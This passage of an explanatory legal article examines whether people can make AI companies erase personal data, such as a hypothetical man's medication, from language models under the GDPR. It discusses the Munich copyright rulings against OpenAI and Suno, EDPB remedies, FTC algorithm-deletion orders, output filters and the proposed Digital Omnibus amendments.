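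MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, reports that OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling in early December 2025. The judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal later that month. OpenAI's appeal was still undecided on July 31, 2026, when the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favor in a second case, against the music generator Suno. That judgment wasn't final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of the copyright questions in a Hungarian case, C-250/25, which the European Audiovisual Observatory listed as pending after the first Munich ruling.

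The first Munich ruling weakens Hamburg's argument about tokens, since a court accepted that a specific text can be present in a model's parameters. But it doesn't settle whether the model contains personal data. Copyright protects the wording of a creative work, so it wouldn't cover the sentence "my brother Tom takes lithium". Data protection law covers that information however it is worded, even if it is false.

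Proof is also harder for a private person. GEMA could compare ChatGPT's answers with published lyrics, and the matches were too long to be a plausible coincidence. Tom has no published text to use for comparison. He also wants the company to stop holding the information, whereas a songwriter may be satisfied with a license fee.

### What regulators can order

Under the EDPB's opinion, a regulator can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, temporarily restrict use of the data, or order the company to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, given the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. The company may be able to avoid erasing the model by retraining it.

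A regulator can also order erasure without a request from the person affected, which matters for people who never learn that their data was used. If other companies run the model, its developer may have to tell them about the erasure. Even if a model is anonymous, regulators can act against its developer for the training.

A regulator is unlikely to make a company destroy a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users because of one phone number. Such an order would be more likely if the company had trained on millions of people's health details without a legal ground. For a personal adapter, destruction is the obvious remedy because it costs almost nothing and harms no other user.

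Hamburg's data protection authority has accepted a filter in practice. In October 2025, it finished a two-year review of LLMoin, a text assistant for the city's civil servants. The system uses a list of blocked information to honor people's objections and their requests for correction and erasure. The authority found the safeguards sufficient, partly because only the city's own staff can use the system, so it might expect more from a public chatbot.

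#### Orders to delete algorithms

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models and algorithms they built from improperly obtained data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures. The company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

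The FTC acted because the companies had deceived users or broken the law on children's privacy, and it took away what they had gained. It didn't have to decide whether an algorithm contains personal data, so the same approach could apply to a language model even if nobody could extract anything from it. But the models in these cases were far smaller and less valuable than a general-purpose chatbot. King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC ordered to delete both data and algorithms, and they noted in 2025 that it had taken no privacy action against a large developer of language models.

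### Pending changes and court cases

The European Commission met with interested groups in July 2025 to discuss applying the GDPR. In November it proposed amendments to the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which will have no effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. Datenschutz PRAXIS's *DSGVO-Reformdiskussion voll in Fahrt* (2025) describes the reform debate as in full swing by the turn of the year.

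One amendment would write the relative view of personal data into the law, so that information wouldn't be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could identify them. Another would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object.

The amendment that matters most for Tom concerns health data and other special categories. Companies would have to try to keep such data out of AI training and remove any they found, whether in the training set or in the model. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people. A reliable filter could then be enough for the sentence about lithium. The wording also implies that a model can contain personal data, which Hamburg's data protection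 authority had denied.

Courts have so far focused more on whether companies may train on personal data than on how people can have it removed. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Pesch criticizes the judges for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that Ireland's regulator had issued the night before. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application because it wasn't urgent enough. Both were emergency proceedings, and neither court decided whether someone can have data erased from a model's weights.

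### Whether a company can stop short of full removal

Companies have a practical argument for filters because unlearning is unreliable, retraining is slow and expensive, and a filter can start protecting Tom the same day. The GDPR also takes account of cost and proportionality in several places, though not in Article 17's list of exceptions.

Pesch also cites research suggesting that removing some people's data from a model may make other people's data easier to extract. Pesch considers unlearning expensive rather than impossible, but accepts that a filter may protect people adequately in some cases.

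Search engines offer a precedent. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google might have to remove certain pages from the results for a person's name, even if the pages stayed online. A chatbot filter similarly leaves the information in existence but makes it much harder to find. The comparison is imperfect because the pages belonged to a newspaper, which had its own right to publish them. An AI company holds the weights itself and has no comparable reason to keep information about Tom's medication in them.

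In a case about lyrics, the Munich court accepted that a company can't easily remove training data from a model but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The law firm suggests filters for existing models, and licensing or retraining for future versions.

The main objection is that the company chose to put the data in the weights. If difficulty excused it from erasure, companies that use shared weights would have lighter duties than those that build something easier to delete, such as separate adapters. Francis and colleagues cite a report in which an EDPB task force on ChatGPT warned that companies can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR.

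Information can also remain in the weights after it has been deleted elsewhere. Pesch gives an example in which someone gets a website or search engine to delete a page about them, but a model trained on the old page keeps repeating its contents.

The case for accepting a filter is weakest once the company has published the weights, since people can run their own copies without it.
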